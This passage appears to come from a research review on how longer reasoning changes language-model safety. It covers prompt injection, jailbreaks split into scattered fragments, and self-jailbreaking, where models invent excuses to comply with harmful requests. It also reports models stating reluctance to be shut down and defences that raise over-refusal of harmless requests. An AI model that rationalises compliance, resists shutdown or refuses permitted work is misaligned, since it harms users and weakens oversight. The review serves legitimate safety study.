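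These results fit the hypothesis, but repeating an instruction is a poor substitute for reasoning. Most of the third model's gain came from receiving the instruction at all. The further rise from 50.8 to 63.2 steps is small given standard errors of eight to ten steps. The experiment therefore mainly shows that a robust model makes better use of a helpful instruction.

In a test on Attack-Bard, the models chose among 30 labels, either immediately or after writing up to 500 tokens of reasoning. On attacked pictures, reasoning raised accuracy from 38.0 to 44.5 percent for the model without adversarial training, from 56.0 to 65.5 percent for the lightly trained one and from 62.0 to 73.0 percent for the extensively trained one. Only the last two gains were statistically significant by the researchers' test. With 200 pictures, the difference between gains of 6.5 and 9.5 points is weak evidence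 of a sharp divide between models with and without adversarial training. Two much larger models without adversarial training, with 72 and 90 billion parameters, gained 5.0 and 0.5 points on a harder version of the task, so size alone did not produce large gains from reasoning.

The most direct evidence comes from InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length about images. Forcing it to write thousands of tokens gave little protection against attacked images. After the researchers trained its image encoder on attacked images, longer reasoning improved accuracy significantly. This comparison is stronger than the one between the LLaVA models because it uses the same model before and after changing one component.

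However, more adversarial training did not always increase the gain from reasoning. Some versions of the encoder made InternVL more accurate on attacked pictures from the start, but it then gained less from a longer reasoning trace. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already produced most of the possible improvement. The hypothesis therefore works better as a condition for reasoning to help than as a rule for how much it will help.

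### Harmful aims that the model has to infer

Safety training largely covers requests whose harmful aim is obvious. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, asked whether models also refuse when they must work out the aim. They divided each of 100 harmful requests into pieces, none of which stated the whole aim. They gave 15 models either the pieces alone or the pieces scattered through up to 64,000 tokens of text from books, followed by a neutral question. For comparison, they placed the complete request in the same texts.

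An automated judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning the response fully carried out the harmful aim, counted as unsafe. When the request was complete, 100 percent of responses were safe without surrounding text and 95 percent were safe at 64,000 tokens. When the request was split into pieces, 55 percent and 42 percent were safe. Most of the drop therefore came from the models having to infer the aim, and the length of the text contributed less. The refusal rates were lower than these percentages, because confused or incomplete answers also counted as safe.

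At 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 responded safely to 75–82 percent of the divided requests, depending on how much inference they required. Gemini 3 Flash responded safely to 2–14 percent, though it also responded safely to only 55 percent of the complete requests at that length.

The models could usually reassemble the divided requests. When the researchers divided harmless requests in the same way, gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, worked out the aim in 95 to 100 percent of cases. With harmful requests at 64,000 tokens, only 40 to 53 percent of its responses were safe. So it could generally work out what a request was for, but it often failed to treat a harmful one as something to refuse.

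More reasoning increased the rate of safe responses. At 64,000 tokens, the larger gpt-oss-120b responded safely 12 percent of the time at low effort, 40 percent at medium and 63 percent at high. Without surrounding text, the figures were 72, 91 and 92 percent. Raising effort from medium to high therefore added little in the short prompts but still helped in the long ones. High effort also more than doubled the length of the reasoning.

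Fu and colleagues classified 900 responses from gpt-oss-20b at 16,000 tokens. The model carried out the aim without recognising it as harmful in 72.7 percent of cases at low effort and 13.0 percent at high effort. Cases in which it warned about the harm but complied anyway fell from 20.3 to 10.0 percent. The traces suggest that extra reasoning mainly gave the model time to notice the harm, although reading them cannot prove that this caused the improvement.

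Additional safety training did not close the gap either. A small reasoning model given extra safety examples improved from 72 to 100 percent on complete requests, but only from 34 to 55 percent on divided ones. It also refused 36 percent of harmless requests in a separate test, up from under 2 percent. The gap looks like a problem of training coverage, since the model learned to refuse the same aims much better in the form it had practised on than in another form.

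### Why the results differ

The experiments conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they varied more than the length of reasoning.

| Experiment | Attacked input | What was judged | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaremba and colleagues | Text with a clear rule | Final answer | Much safer |
| Zaremba and colleagues | Adaptively reworded harmful requests | Final answer | Little effect |
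| Wu and colleagues | Prompt injection and extraction | Final answer | Safer |
| Wu and colleagues | The same | Trace | Less safe |
| McDonald and colleagues | Images, ordinary encoder | Final answer | Little effect |
| McDonald and colleagues | Images, strengthened encoder | Final answer | Safer |
| Fu and colleagues | Harmful aims in pieces | Final answer | Safer, with many failures left |

The clearest reversal in the results depends on whether the reasoning trace is visible. With longer reasoning, unwanted material appeared less often in the same models' answers but more often in their traces. A developer therefore has to know which text an attacker can read or use.

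Longer reasoning affects text and image tasks differently mostly because it depends on the model understanding the input. A model that mistakes a bird for a swimmer will reason about the swimmer. InternVL supports this explanation well, because strengthening its image encoder was enough to make longer reasoning useful.

Training coverage explains the text results less well. Safety training covers plain harmful requests best, yet longer reasoning gave almost no gain on them in the open models, which still had plenty of room to improve. The gain was large when harmful aims were split into scattered pieces, which are less familiar to the models. Reasoning probably helps when the model still has something to work out, such as which text is an instruction or what several fragments mean together. A plain request for help with a burglary leaves little to work out, so the response depends mainly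 on what training has taught the model to refuse.

Training also affects what a model does with the extra reasoning. In *Safety Paradox* (2026), Hoang, Le and colleagues tested one jailbreak and found that more reasoning effort brought attack success close to zero for GPT-OSS, hardly changed it for Claude Sonnet 4.6, raised it for Qwen 3.6 and had an uneven effect on GPT-5. They attribute the GPT-OSS result to training that taught the models to reason about safety rules. Fu and colleagues varied effort only in GPT-OSS models, so their results on scattered aims may not generalise to other models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which reports on a public competition to attack 13 models, likewise found that robustness depended more on model family and training method than on general capability.

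The strength of the attacker also matters. OpenAI's web-page test used fixed instructions, and enough reasoning defeated them in most settings. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used an attacking model trained with reinforcement learning. Raising GPT-5.6-Terra from low to high effort reduced the attacker's success rate within ten attempts only from 48.4 to 43.6 percent.

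## Experiments on longer reasoning without an attacker

Longer reasoning can also change how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it. Some of these changes come from the extra length, so a developer can limit them by lowering the reasoning budget. Others come from the training that taught the model to reason at length, and a lower budget may not remove these because they can appear even in short traces.

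### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which accuracy falls as models reason for longer, a pattern known as inverse scaling. They tested nine models from the first half of 2025: three Claude models, OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open models DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B.

The simplest tasks were to count two objects. In one example, the user had an apple and an orange, and the question at the end of the prompt was how many fruits there were. In between, the researchers put one to five distractors, which were probability statements in one version and snippets of Python code in the other. The correct answer was always two. Another task was to predict a student's grade from habits such as studying and sleep. The last was to solve logic puzzles by matching people with their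 properties from a list of clues.

The researchers compared reasoning lengths in two ways. In the first, they told the model to use up a stated number of tokens or, for OpenAI models, raised the effort setting. In the second, they let the model choose the length, drew five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest reasoning. They then compared accuracy across the ranks. Each rank contains one answer to every question, so hard questions can't dominate the ranks with the longest reasoning.

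| Task | Told to reason for longer | Naturally longer traces |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, probability distractors | Claude models worse; OpenAI models near-perfect throughout; Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B better; DeepSeek-R1 no clear trend | Claude and open models worse; o4-mini slightly worse; o3 and o3-mini near-perfect |
| Counting, code distractors | Claude models worse; OpenAI models better; open models no clear trend | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 worse; little clear change in the others |
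| Predicting grades without examples | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 worse; Qwen3-32B better; no clear trend in the others | Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini worse; no clear trend in the others |
| Logic puzzles | Claude models and o3-mini better; no clear trend in the others | All nine worse |

With probability distractors, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to between 85 and 90 percent under both methods. With five distractors in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent on its shortest natural traces to 30 percent on its longest, but showed no such decline when the model was told to reason for longer.

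The two methods can disagree because a natural trace may be long as a result of the model struggling with the problem. A model that makes a mistake, reaches a contradiction and starts testing alternatives writes more and is also less likely to answer correctly. Gema and colleagues saw this kind of unfocused testing in the longest puzzle traces. On the puzzles, all nine models did worse in their longer natural traces, but four of them improved when told to reason for longer. Much of the decline in the natural puzzle traces is therefore probably not caused by length.

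The Claude models' decline on the counting tasks is stronger evidence that length itself does harm, since it mostly appeared under both methods. With probability distractors, it also persisted when models were told they need not use their full reasoning budget. In the traces, models often considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractors, as if every detail in the prompt had to matter. Longer reasoning had helped models ignore irrelevant text in the previous section's prompt-injection tests, but those prompts included instructions about what to ignore, which the counting prompts lacked.

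OpenAI's models were less affected by these distractors but had trouble when a problem resembled a familiar one. In one variant, the prompt gives the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, as in the birthday paradox, but the question is only how many rooms there are. When the paradox was easy to recognise, o3 tended to apply its complicated solution. Adding distractors made the paradox harder to recognise, and o3's accuracy improved.

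In the grades task, study hours were the best predictor of the true grade, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted little. When the prompt included 8 or 16 example students and their grades, accuracy no longer declined with longer reasoning for any model except o3-mini. Extra reasoning seems riskier when the prompt contains no data for checking a plausible theory.

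The researchers designed these tasks to produce inverse scaling, in which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, so the experiments show that it occurs but not that it is common. They found no such decline on four standard sets of school arithmetic problems, one of which included irrelevant facts. Distractors about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment lowered counting accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

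### Stated attitudes to being shut down

Gema and colleagues also gave the nine models 15 sets of multiple-choice safety questions, on subjects such as seeking power, coordinating with other AI systems and accepting changes to their goals. They varied the length of the models' reasoning only through instructions. Most of the 135 combinations of model and question set showed no trend or an unclear one.

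The main exception was a set of 953 questions about self-preservation. One question is whether the model is okay with its developers unplugging it now that they have built a better assistant. As reasoning got longer, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off fell from 60 to 47 percent. The share for o3 rose from 72 to 76 percent, and DeepSeek-R1's stayed at 71 to 72 percent. A fall of 13 percentage points over 953 questions is too large to be chance, even though a few trends would appear by chance among 135 combinations.

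Several models also gave fewer of the desired answers about accepting new training objectives with reasoning turned on than with it off. Reasoning for longer made little further difference.

It is less clear that Claude Sonnet 4 became more dangerous. Without reasoning, it tended to deny having feelings about being turned off. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described "a deep reluctance", while also asking whether this preference was real or simulated. The scoring counts the flat denial as the aligned answer, though the longer answer may be just as honest. The question also invites introspection, and a model told to fill thousands of tokens will produce more of it. Saying it is not okay with being unplugged is also very different from trying to prevent the shutdown.

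A developer who ran this test only without reasoning would have overestimated the model's acceptance of shutdown at the full reasoning budget by 13 percentage points.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

When a model gets something wrong, it may make the same mistake in every run or a different one each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which kind dominates as models reason for longer. They ran the same model many times on the same question and split its expected error into two parts:

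error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the correct one, and variance is how much single answers scatter around that average. They define error-incoherence as the share of all error that comes from variance,

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error,

with both sums running over the questions. It is 0 if every mistake is perfectly repeatable and 1 if the average answer is always right and only the scatter causes errors.

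Suppose a question has two options and the model picks the right one with probability q. With squared error, the squared bias is 2(1 − q)², the variance is 2q(1 − q) and the total is 2(1 − q), so error-incoherence is simply q. Now take two models that are each wrong 10 percent of the time. The first has a 10 percent chance of error on every question, and its error-incoherence is 0.9. The second is always wrong on the same tenth of the questions and always right on the rest, which gives 0. (The researchers' main measure uses KL divergence in place of squared error, with similar results.)

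If the error is complying with a harmful request, error-incoherence affects how fast ASR@N grows with the number of attempts. Repeated attempts would eventually succeed on nearly every request to the first model, but only on the same tenth of requests to the second.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included science questions, real programming problems and the safety questions that Gema and colleagues used. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the model reasoned for longer or took more actions.

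Those are also the harder questions, so the researchers separated length from difficulty by splitting the runs on each question at their median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones but substantially more incoherent, meaning that their errors were more scattered.

Raising the reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that a larger budget leaves more room for backtracking and correction. As with the logic puzzles, an unusually long trace seems to be a warning sign, but a larger budget can be harmless or helpful. A monitor could look for such traces by comparing each trace's length with what is usual for the same kind of request.

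When the researchers let the models write freely instead of choosing from set answers, responses to the safety questions varied more on questions that drew longer reasoning, as with the other questions. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every run. The lower acceptance of shutdown at long reasoning budgets may therefore reflect less consistent answers as much as a stronger preference to keep running.

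Hägele and colleagues draw the broad conclusion that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They found that larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small models to imitate an optimisation procedure step by step. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, which suggests that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

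This is weak evidence for a forecast about misaligned goals. The tasks had clear correct answers and, as the researchers say, no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. Where such a mismatch exists, they expect most of the error to be consistent; a model that has learned to game its tests, for example, would do so reliably.

Error-incoherence is also a share of total error, so it can rise while a model improves. In the two-option example, if a model goes from being wrong half the time to a tenth of the time, its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

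Averaging E independent answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini for groups of up to 32 answers. Averaging works for questions, but an agent cannot use it to correct an irreversible action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

### Forced reasoning and the spread of answers

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, argue that forcing a model to keep reasoning mainly makes its answers more varied. They tested three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its output), repeatedly blocking the stop signal and adding the word "Wait".

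Accuracy usually rose and then fell as reasoning got longer. On school mathematics problems, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, answered 82.2 percent correctly with its normal 385 tokens. Its accuracy rose to 87.3 percent at about 1,100 tokens and dropped to 70.3 percent at about 16,000.

Their explanation treats answers as points on a line. Suppose a model's answers follow a normal distribution centred on 2, while correct answers lie between −0.5 and 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.5, nearly all answers fall close to 2 and only 0.1 percent are correct. Widening the standard deviation to 1.5 raises the success rate to 11 percent, because more answers fall in the correct range. At 5, the answers are so spread out that the rate drops to 7 percent. The model's typical answer is 2 throughout, so it has not become any better at the problem.

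Ghosal and colleagues work with a bell-shaped reward of width σᵣ instead of a sharp region. If the model's answers have standard deviation σ and their centre lies a distance d from the best answer, the average reward is proportional to

exp(−d² / 2(σᵣ² + σ²)) / √(σᵣ² + σ²).

The exponential term grows as the answers spread out, because more of them reach the region of high reward. The square root in the denominator grows too, because the answers also spread to places with no reward. The two effects balance when σᵣ² + σ² = d². If the model's answers already centre on the best one, d is zero and any extra spread lowers the average.

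Forced reasoning widened the distribution of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's final answers, as measured by entropy, which is higher when the answers are more varied. On the school problems, entropy rose twelvefold, from 0.23 to 2.79, as the trace grew from 385 to about 6,100 tokens. On harder problems, it rose from 0.02 to 3.0, and accuracy fell from 83.2 to 78.3 percent after a small initial gain.

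This evidence supports their account of the decline better than their claim that the early gain is an illusion. A model that starts at 82 percent accuracy already centres on the right answer for most questions, and on those questions extra spread can only lower accuracy. For spread alone to raise overall accuracy by five points, it would have to help a great deal on the few remaining questions. It seems at least as likely that the model is simply correcting mistakes. A test would be to check whether the model's most common answer also improves, since spreading the answers out never changes the most common one in the normal-distribution example.

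The finding also appears to conflict with that of Hägele and colleagues, who found that larger reasoning budgets made most models slightly more consistent. The likely reason is that they used the budget settings that developers provide, whereas adding "Wait" makes a model continue past the point where it would have stopped, into text unlike its training data. The models also differed greatly in size and training.

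Ghosal and colleagues recommend dividing the tokens among several separate reasoning traces and taking a majority vote. With 16,000 tokens, this raised the smallest model's accuracy on the school problems by 10.1 percentage points, while forcing the model to extend a single trace lowered it by 11.8 points.

For a model that reliably refuses harmful requests, d is zero, so any widening of its behaviour would make it less safe. But the effect in mathematics may not carry over to refusals, since Qwen3-8B's refusal rate stayed about the same at every reasoning budget in the previous section's tests.

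### Self-jailbreaking after harmless training

Agarwal and colleagues suspect from their results on hard problems that whether longer traces help may depend on the training algorithm. They link the models that do best with short traces on these problems to GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that treats long and short traces unequally. One of their own results fits this explanation poorly, because a model trained with a variant meant to reduce that bias still gained nothing from longer traces on hard problems. On easy problems, shorter traces were more accurate in all eight of their models.

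Training on reasoning can also weaken safety directly. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compared nine open reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, to the safety-trained models they were built from. The additional training covered subjects such as mathematics, science and programming and was not meant to affect safety. The test used 313 plainly worded harmful requests with no jailbreak.

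The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5 percent of the requests, while the reasoning models did so for 60 to 95 percent. An answer counted as harmful if it contained even one useful detail. This low threshold applied to both groups, so it doesn't explain the gap.

In 20 to 60 percent of the harmful cases, the model's trace showed what Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking, in which the model generates a reason to comply that the user never gave. For instance, when one model was asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, its trace included the possibility that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. Other traces treated the request as hypothetical or as material for a story.

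The models could still identify harmful requests. In more than 85 percent of the self-jailbreaking traces, the model correctly stated that the request was harmful or illegal, and when asked directly, the models classified 95 to 99 percent of the requests as unsafe. Yong and Bach also searched the 1,000 examples used to train one of the models, s1.1, for phrases typical of the excuses and found none, so the model had not copied them from that data.

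Their explanation is that reasoning training makes the model more likely to comply with requests in general, and the invented excuse then lowers the model's estimate of how harmful the particular request is. Measurements of the internal state of a 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model were consistent with this. When the researchers replaced an excuse with a different sentence and left the earlier reasoning unchanged, the shift towards compliance disappeared. Self-jailbreaking explains only part of the problem, since many harmful answers followed traces without it.

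Every reasoning model in this test had a fixed budget of 500 tokens, so very long traces did not cause the jump from under 5 percent to at least 60 percent. But a model can only justify complying in its reasoning if it writes some, and Yong and Bach cite earlier work in which reasoning models became much safer when forced to answer without thinking. Both the additional training and the presence of a trace seem to matter, but the experiment cannot show whether 5,000 tokens would be worse than 500.

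Yong and Bach retrained the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model from its starting point, adding only 50 examples of reasoning about safety rules to the 1,000 ordinary ones. The rate of harmful answers fell from 80.2 to 4.9 percent, with no loss of accuracy in mathematics and science. The same method lowered the rate from 81.7 to 8.1 percent in a model based on Llama. It worked less well on a large collection of jailbreaks, where the retrained s1.1 model's rate of harmful answers fell from 90.7 to 19.7 percent.

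About 37 percent of the repaired model's safe responses still contained a self-jailbreaking attempt in the trace. The training had mainly made the model less likely to give an unsafe answer after such an attempt. That is enough for a product that shows only the final answer, but users who can read the trace would still see the attempts.

*ThinkSafe* (2026) also reports that reasoning training can reduce safety, and proposes a repair that needs no outside examples. The model receives harmful prompts with an instruction to refuse, writes its reasoning for the refusal and then trains on that text. Because the model wrote the text, it resembles the model's normal output, which helps preserve the model's other abilities.

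Models can reason at length and still refuse harmful requests. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026), models refused nearly 100 percent of harmful prompts both with no reasoning and with up to 4,096 tokens of it, and the refusal rates diverged only under attack. The high rates that Yong and Bach measured therefore seem to result from reasoning training that left out safety, not from a flaw that every reasoning model must have.

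### Changing the weights during use

Test-time training can weaken refusals without any longer trace. In the simplest form, the model takes a few training steps to predict the text of the user's prompt, answers with the altered weights and then discards them. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* tested this on seven open models with 50 plainly worded harmful requests and ten answers to each. The average ASR@10 rose from 4 to 17 percent. Nobody had rewritten the prompts or supplied harmful examples. (An attacker who could supply such examples raised the figure to 95 percent.)

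The effect varied by model. In the worst settings, ASR@10 rose from 2 to 38 percent for Qwen2.5 7B and from 2 to 24 percent for Llama 3 8B. It stayed at or below 2 percent for Qwen3 32B and 8 percent for Llama 3 70B, although the researchers did not tune the training settings separately for these larger models. When they repeated the test through a commercial fine-tuning service, neither Qwen3 8B nor GPT-OSS 120B gave any harmful answers.

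Results did not steadily worsen with more training steps. Gemma 7B went from 10 percent to 18 percent after one step, then fell to 6 percent after two. Each of the 50 requests accounts for two percentage points, so some of these changes are probably due to chance, though the larger increases are less likely to be.

The models always trained on the harmful request they then answered, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of changing the weights at all from the effect of training on harmful text. Training on a harmless document before asking the harmful question would help separate the two, and would be closer to how most people would use the method.

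Test-time training can also produce outputs that automated judges misclassify. A model that trains on a single prompt can start to produce gibberish, repeat the prompt, or agree to help and then say nothing of substance. The researchers collected 50 such outputs from all their experiments, including those with an attacker, and a standard judge marked every one as unsafe. Adding them to 300 ordinary answers that people had labelled lowered the judge's accuracy from 91 to 78 percent.

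A second check, in which a language model first decides whether an answer is meaningful, caught all 50 meaningless answers and raised accuracy to 92.3 percent. The judge still made the same 27 mistakes on the ordinary answers. The increase from 4 to 17 percent was measured with this check in place, so meaningless text does not explain it. Without the check, the measured attack success rates would have been up to 13 percentage points too high.

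## Measurements of when a model decides to refuse

Longer reasoning can change whether a model refuses only if the outcome is still open when the reasoning begins. Qwen3-8B refused harmful requests about equally often at every reasoning budget, as one would expect if the prompt alone usually determined the outcome. Researchers have tried to find when a model decides by measuring its internal states and by rerunning it from different points in the reasoning trace. "Decision" here means only the point after which the outcome hardly varies.

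### Probes, directions and resampling

While a model processes text, each of its layers computes a hidden state for every token, which is a list of several thousand numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from that list, such as whether the model will end up refusing. It computes

P(refusal) = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the hidden state and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples, then test the probe on new ones. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen refusal gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen compliant answer. A useless probe scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

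A refusal direction is the mean hidden state over prompts that a model refuses minus the mean over prompts that it answers. How far any other hidden state extends along this direction serves as a refusal signal. Researchers can also add or remove the direction while the model runs to test whether it affects refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) tested both interventions on chat models that had no reasoning traces. Removing the direction led the models to comply with harmful requests that they had nearly always refused, and adding it led them to refuse harmless ones. The paper's title now looks too strong, because *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them had much the same effect on refusal and over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests).

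Resampling needs no access to hidden states. Researchers cut a trace at some point, generate many continuations from there and count the refusals. If a fraction q of the continuations are refusals, 4q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the outcome still is at that point. It equals 1 when half of the continuations are refusals and 0 when all or none are.

### Refusal in the first few words

A chat model without a reasoning trace has to refuse at once or start complying. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-2 and Gemma chat models with the same models before safety training. It measured the KL divergence between the two versions at each token of harmful answers to 330 requests. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later, so safety training had mainly changed how answers begin.

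The Llama-2 chat model opened 96 percent of its responses to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Supplying the first words of a refusal was nearly enough to stop the version without safety training from giving harmful answers, cutting its rate from 69 percent to between 2 and 16 percent. When the researchers instead supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose quickly from near zero to over 50 percent.

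Qi and colleagues attribute this to training that gave the models few chances to learn to recover from a harmful opening. People who write example refusals do not begin by complying, and in reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening. Later training methods affect text further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports one that suppressed unsafe text 20 to 100 tokens into an answer nearly three times as strongly as a standard method did.

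A reasoning trace puts hundreds or thousands of tokens between the prompt and the answer, so it could in principle remove this weakness.

### An outcome readable from the first token

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora tested four open reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B) on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts. Most of the harmful prompts used ready-made jailbreak wording, which no attacker adapted to the models' refusals. The harmless prompts came from collections that test for over-refusal, so many look suspicious. Four automated judges voted on whether each final answer was a refusal.

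A probe on the hidden state of the first thinking token predicted the final outcome with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. These scores were computed separately for harmful and harmless prompts, so the probe did more than tell the two kinds apart. A classifier given only the first word did barely better than chance. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end, before the model had written anything.

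The researchers then cut traces at 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of their length and drew eight final answers from each cut. Even at 20 percent, the openness measure 4q(1 − q) averaged less than 0.2, whereas eight coin flips would average 0.875. Some traces may still have been undecided, because an average of 0.2 could mean either that 94 percent of answers agreed at every cut or that 77 percent of the cut traces were fully settled and the other 23 percent were still coin flips.

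As the researchers describe it, the procedure also draws the answers straight from the cut trace, without letting the model finish thinking. It therefore shows that a fifth of a trace usually leads to consistent answers, but not that the remaining four-fifths would change nothing. A model that refuses every time when stopped early could still comply every time when allowed to continue.

Comparing answers given with and without thinking avoids this problem. When models answered each prompt 32 times in each mode, thinking changed the majority outcome for 3 to 30 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. No model improved on both sets. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3 and Phi-4 tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests when they thought, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both.

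Varying the thinking budget gave similar results. Ri and colleagues also forced the models to think past their natural stopping point, which made little further difference to either rate. Forced continuation seems to improve or worsen refusal less than it does accuracy in mathematics.

Traces often look more deliberative than these results suggest. For 500 of the prompts, three language models labelled each sentence of a trace as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15 and 34 percent of traces switched sides at least once. The researchers drew 100 answers from just before and just after each switch, and 71 to 92 percent of switches had no statistically significant effect. About three-quarters of all switches came when at least 95 percent of answers already agreed. With 100 answers on each side, the test would usually miss a shift in the refusal rate from 50 to 60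 percent, so a few of the switches without a significant effect may have mattered slightly. The switches that did have a significant effect nearly always moved the outcome towards the side the text had switched to, so these models do sometimes really deliberate about safety, but rarely.

### Existing defences on the same models

Ri and colleagues applied nine published defences to the four models. Six retrain the model, and three insert safety reminders or checks into the trace. The simplest of the nine puts a short safety reminder at the start of the trace. None of the 36 combinations of defence and model lowered both harmful compliance and over-refusal.

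| Model | Harmful compliance, no defence | With reminder | Over-refusal, no defence | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 68.2% | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 30.7% | 21.2% | 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 31.9% | 38.5% | 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 22.5% | 44.9% | 48.8% |

Retraining had larger effects of the same kind. One method cut Olmo-3's harmful compliance to 17.7 percent and raised its over-refusal to 49.9 percent. Another raised GPT-OSS-20B's harmful compliance from 26.5 to 71.7 percent and cut its over-refusal to 14.8 percent, perhaps because the new examples displaced earlier safety training.

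These rates exaggerate the effect on ordinary users, who seldom write harmless requests that look dangerous. Even so, a defence that taught models to tell such requests from harmful ones should have lowered both numbers. The inserted reminders did not make the traces more deliberative either. In nearly every case, the traces switched between refusal and compliance less often, and fewer switches affected the outcome.

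### Decisions along the trace

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, in the 2026 version of *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, attribute a larger role in refusal to the trace. They also tested Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, along with two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each of 2,446 prompts, they generated five traces and drew five answers from each, scoring every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. Answers from the same trace varied less than answers from different traces, which would not be expected if the prompt alone determined the model's chance of refusing or complying.

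| Model | Average standard deviation, all answers to a prompt | Average standard deviation, answers from one trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Small samples produce part of this drop. If only one answer in 25 complies, the standard deviation is 0.20 over all 25 answers but averages 0.08 within the five traces, even if the trace has no influence on the answer. But they can't explain the prompts on which every answer from one trace complied and every answer from another refused. On such prompts, anyone measuring ASR@N has to generate a new trace for each attempt, because repeated answers from one trace would nearly all agree.

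The researchers next picked 32 of these prompts for each of two models. They resampled from the end of each sentence, letting the model finish its thinking every time. In the distilled Llama model, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one request, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 runs each. The same openings had similar effects in the distilled Qwen model, possibly because both models had learned to imitate traces from the same teacher.

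In GPT-OSS-20B, the range of likely outcomes narrowed more gradually over the whole trace. This may be because its developer had trained it to reason about safety policies, or because it is the larger of the two models. The researchers chose prompts on which the trace mattered, so the 32 cases show how such decisions unfold but not how common they are.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, found evidence that the reasoning trace affects whether a distilled Llama model refuses. They altered the model's internal activations to push it from refusal towards compliance. This reversed 39 percent of refusals when the original trace stayed in place and 70 percent when they removed it, so the trace had been helping to maintain the refusals. When the model rewrote its trace under the same alteration, 94 percent of refusals reversed. The new trace preserved 48 percent of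 that effect after the alteration ended.

Traces can also drift towards refusal. *AdvChain* (2025) examined harmless requests that models wrongly refused after starting out helpfully. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, the early steps averaged above 4.5, but scores in the second half often fell below 2. A small, needless hesitation seemed to grow as the model continued from it, much like the trajectory effects in the first section. These cases were also selected because they showed this pattern, and the tone of a trace may not change at the same point as the likely outcome.

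### Refusal signals that collapse

Two studies found sudden drops in the refusal signal, one near the start of the trace and the other near the end. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to recognise refusals and applied it at every position. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the probe's score rose, stayed high through most of the trace and then fell abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer. Well-aligned models showed little or no fall. The researchers conclude that the poorly aligned models intend to refuse until something suppresses that intention.

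They traced the fall to a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Switching off about 3 percent of heads reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10 percent, which is good evidence that processing near the end of the trace can change the outcome. They caution that such interventions may damage other abilities and that models can partly compensate for missing components.

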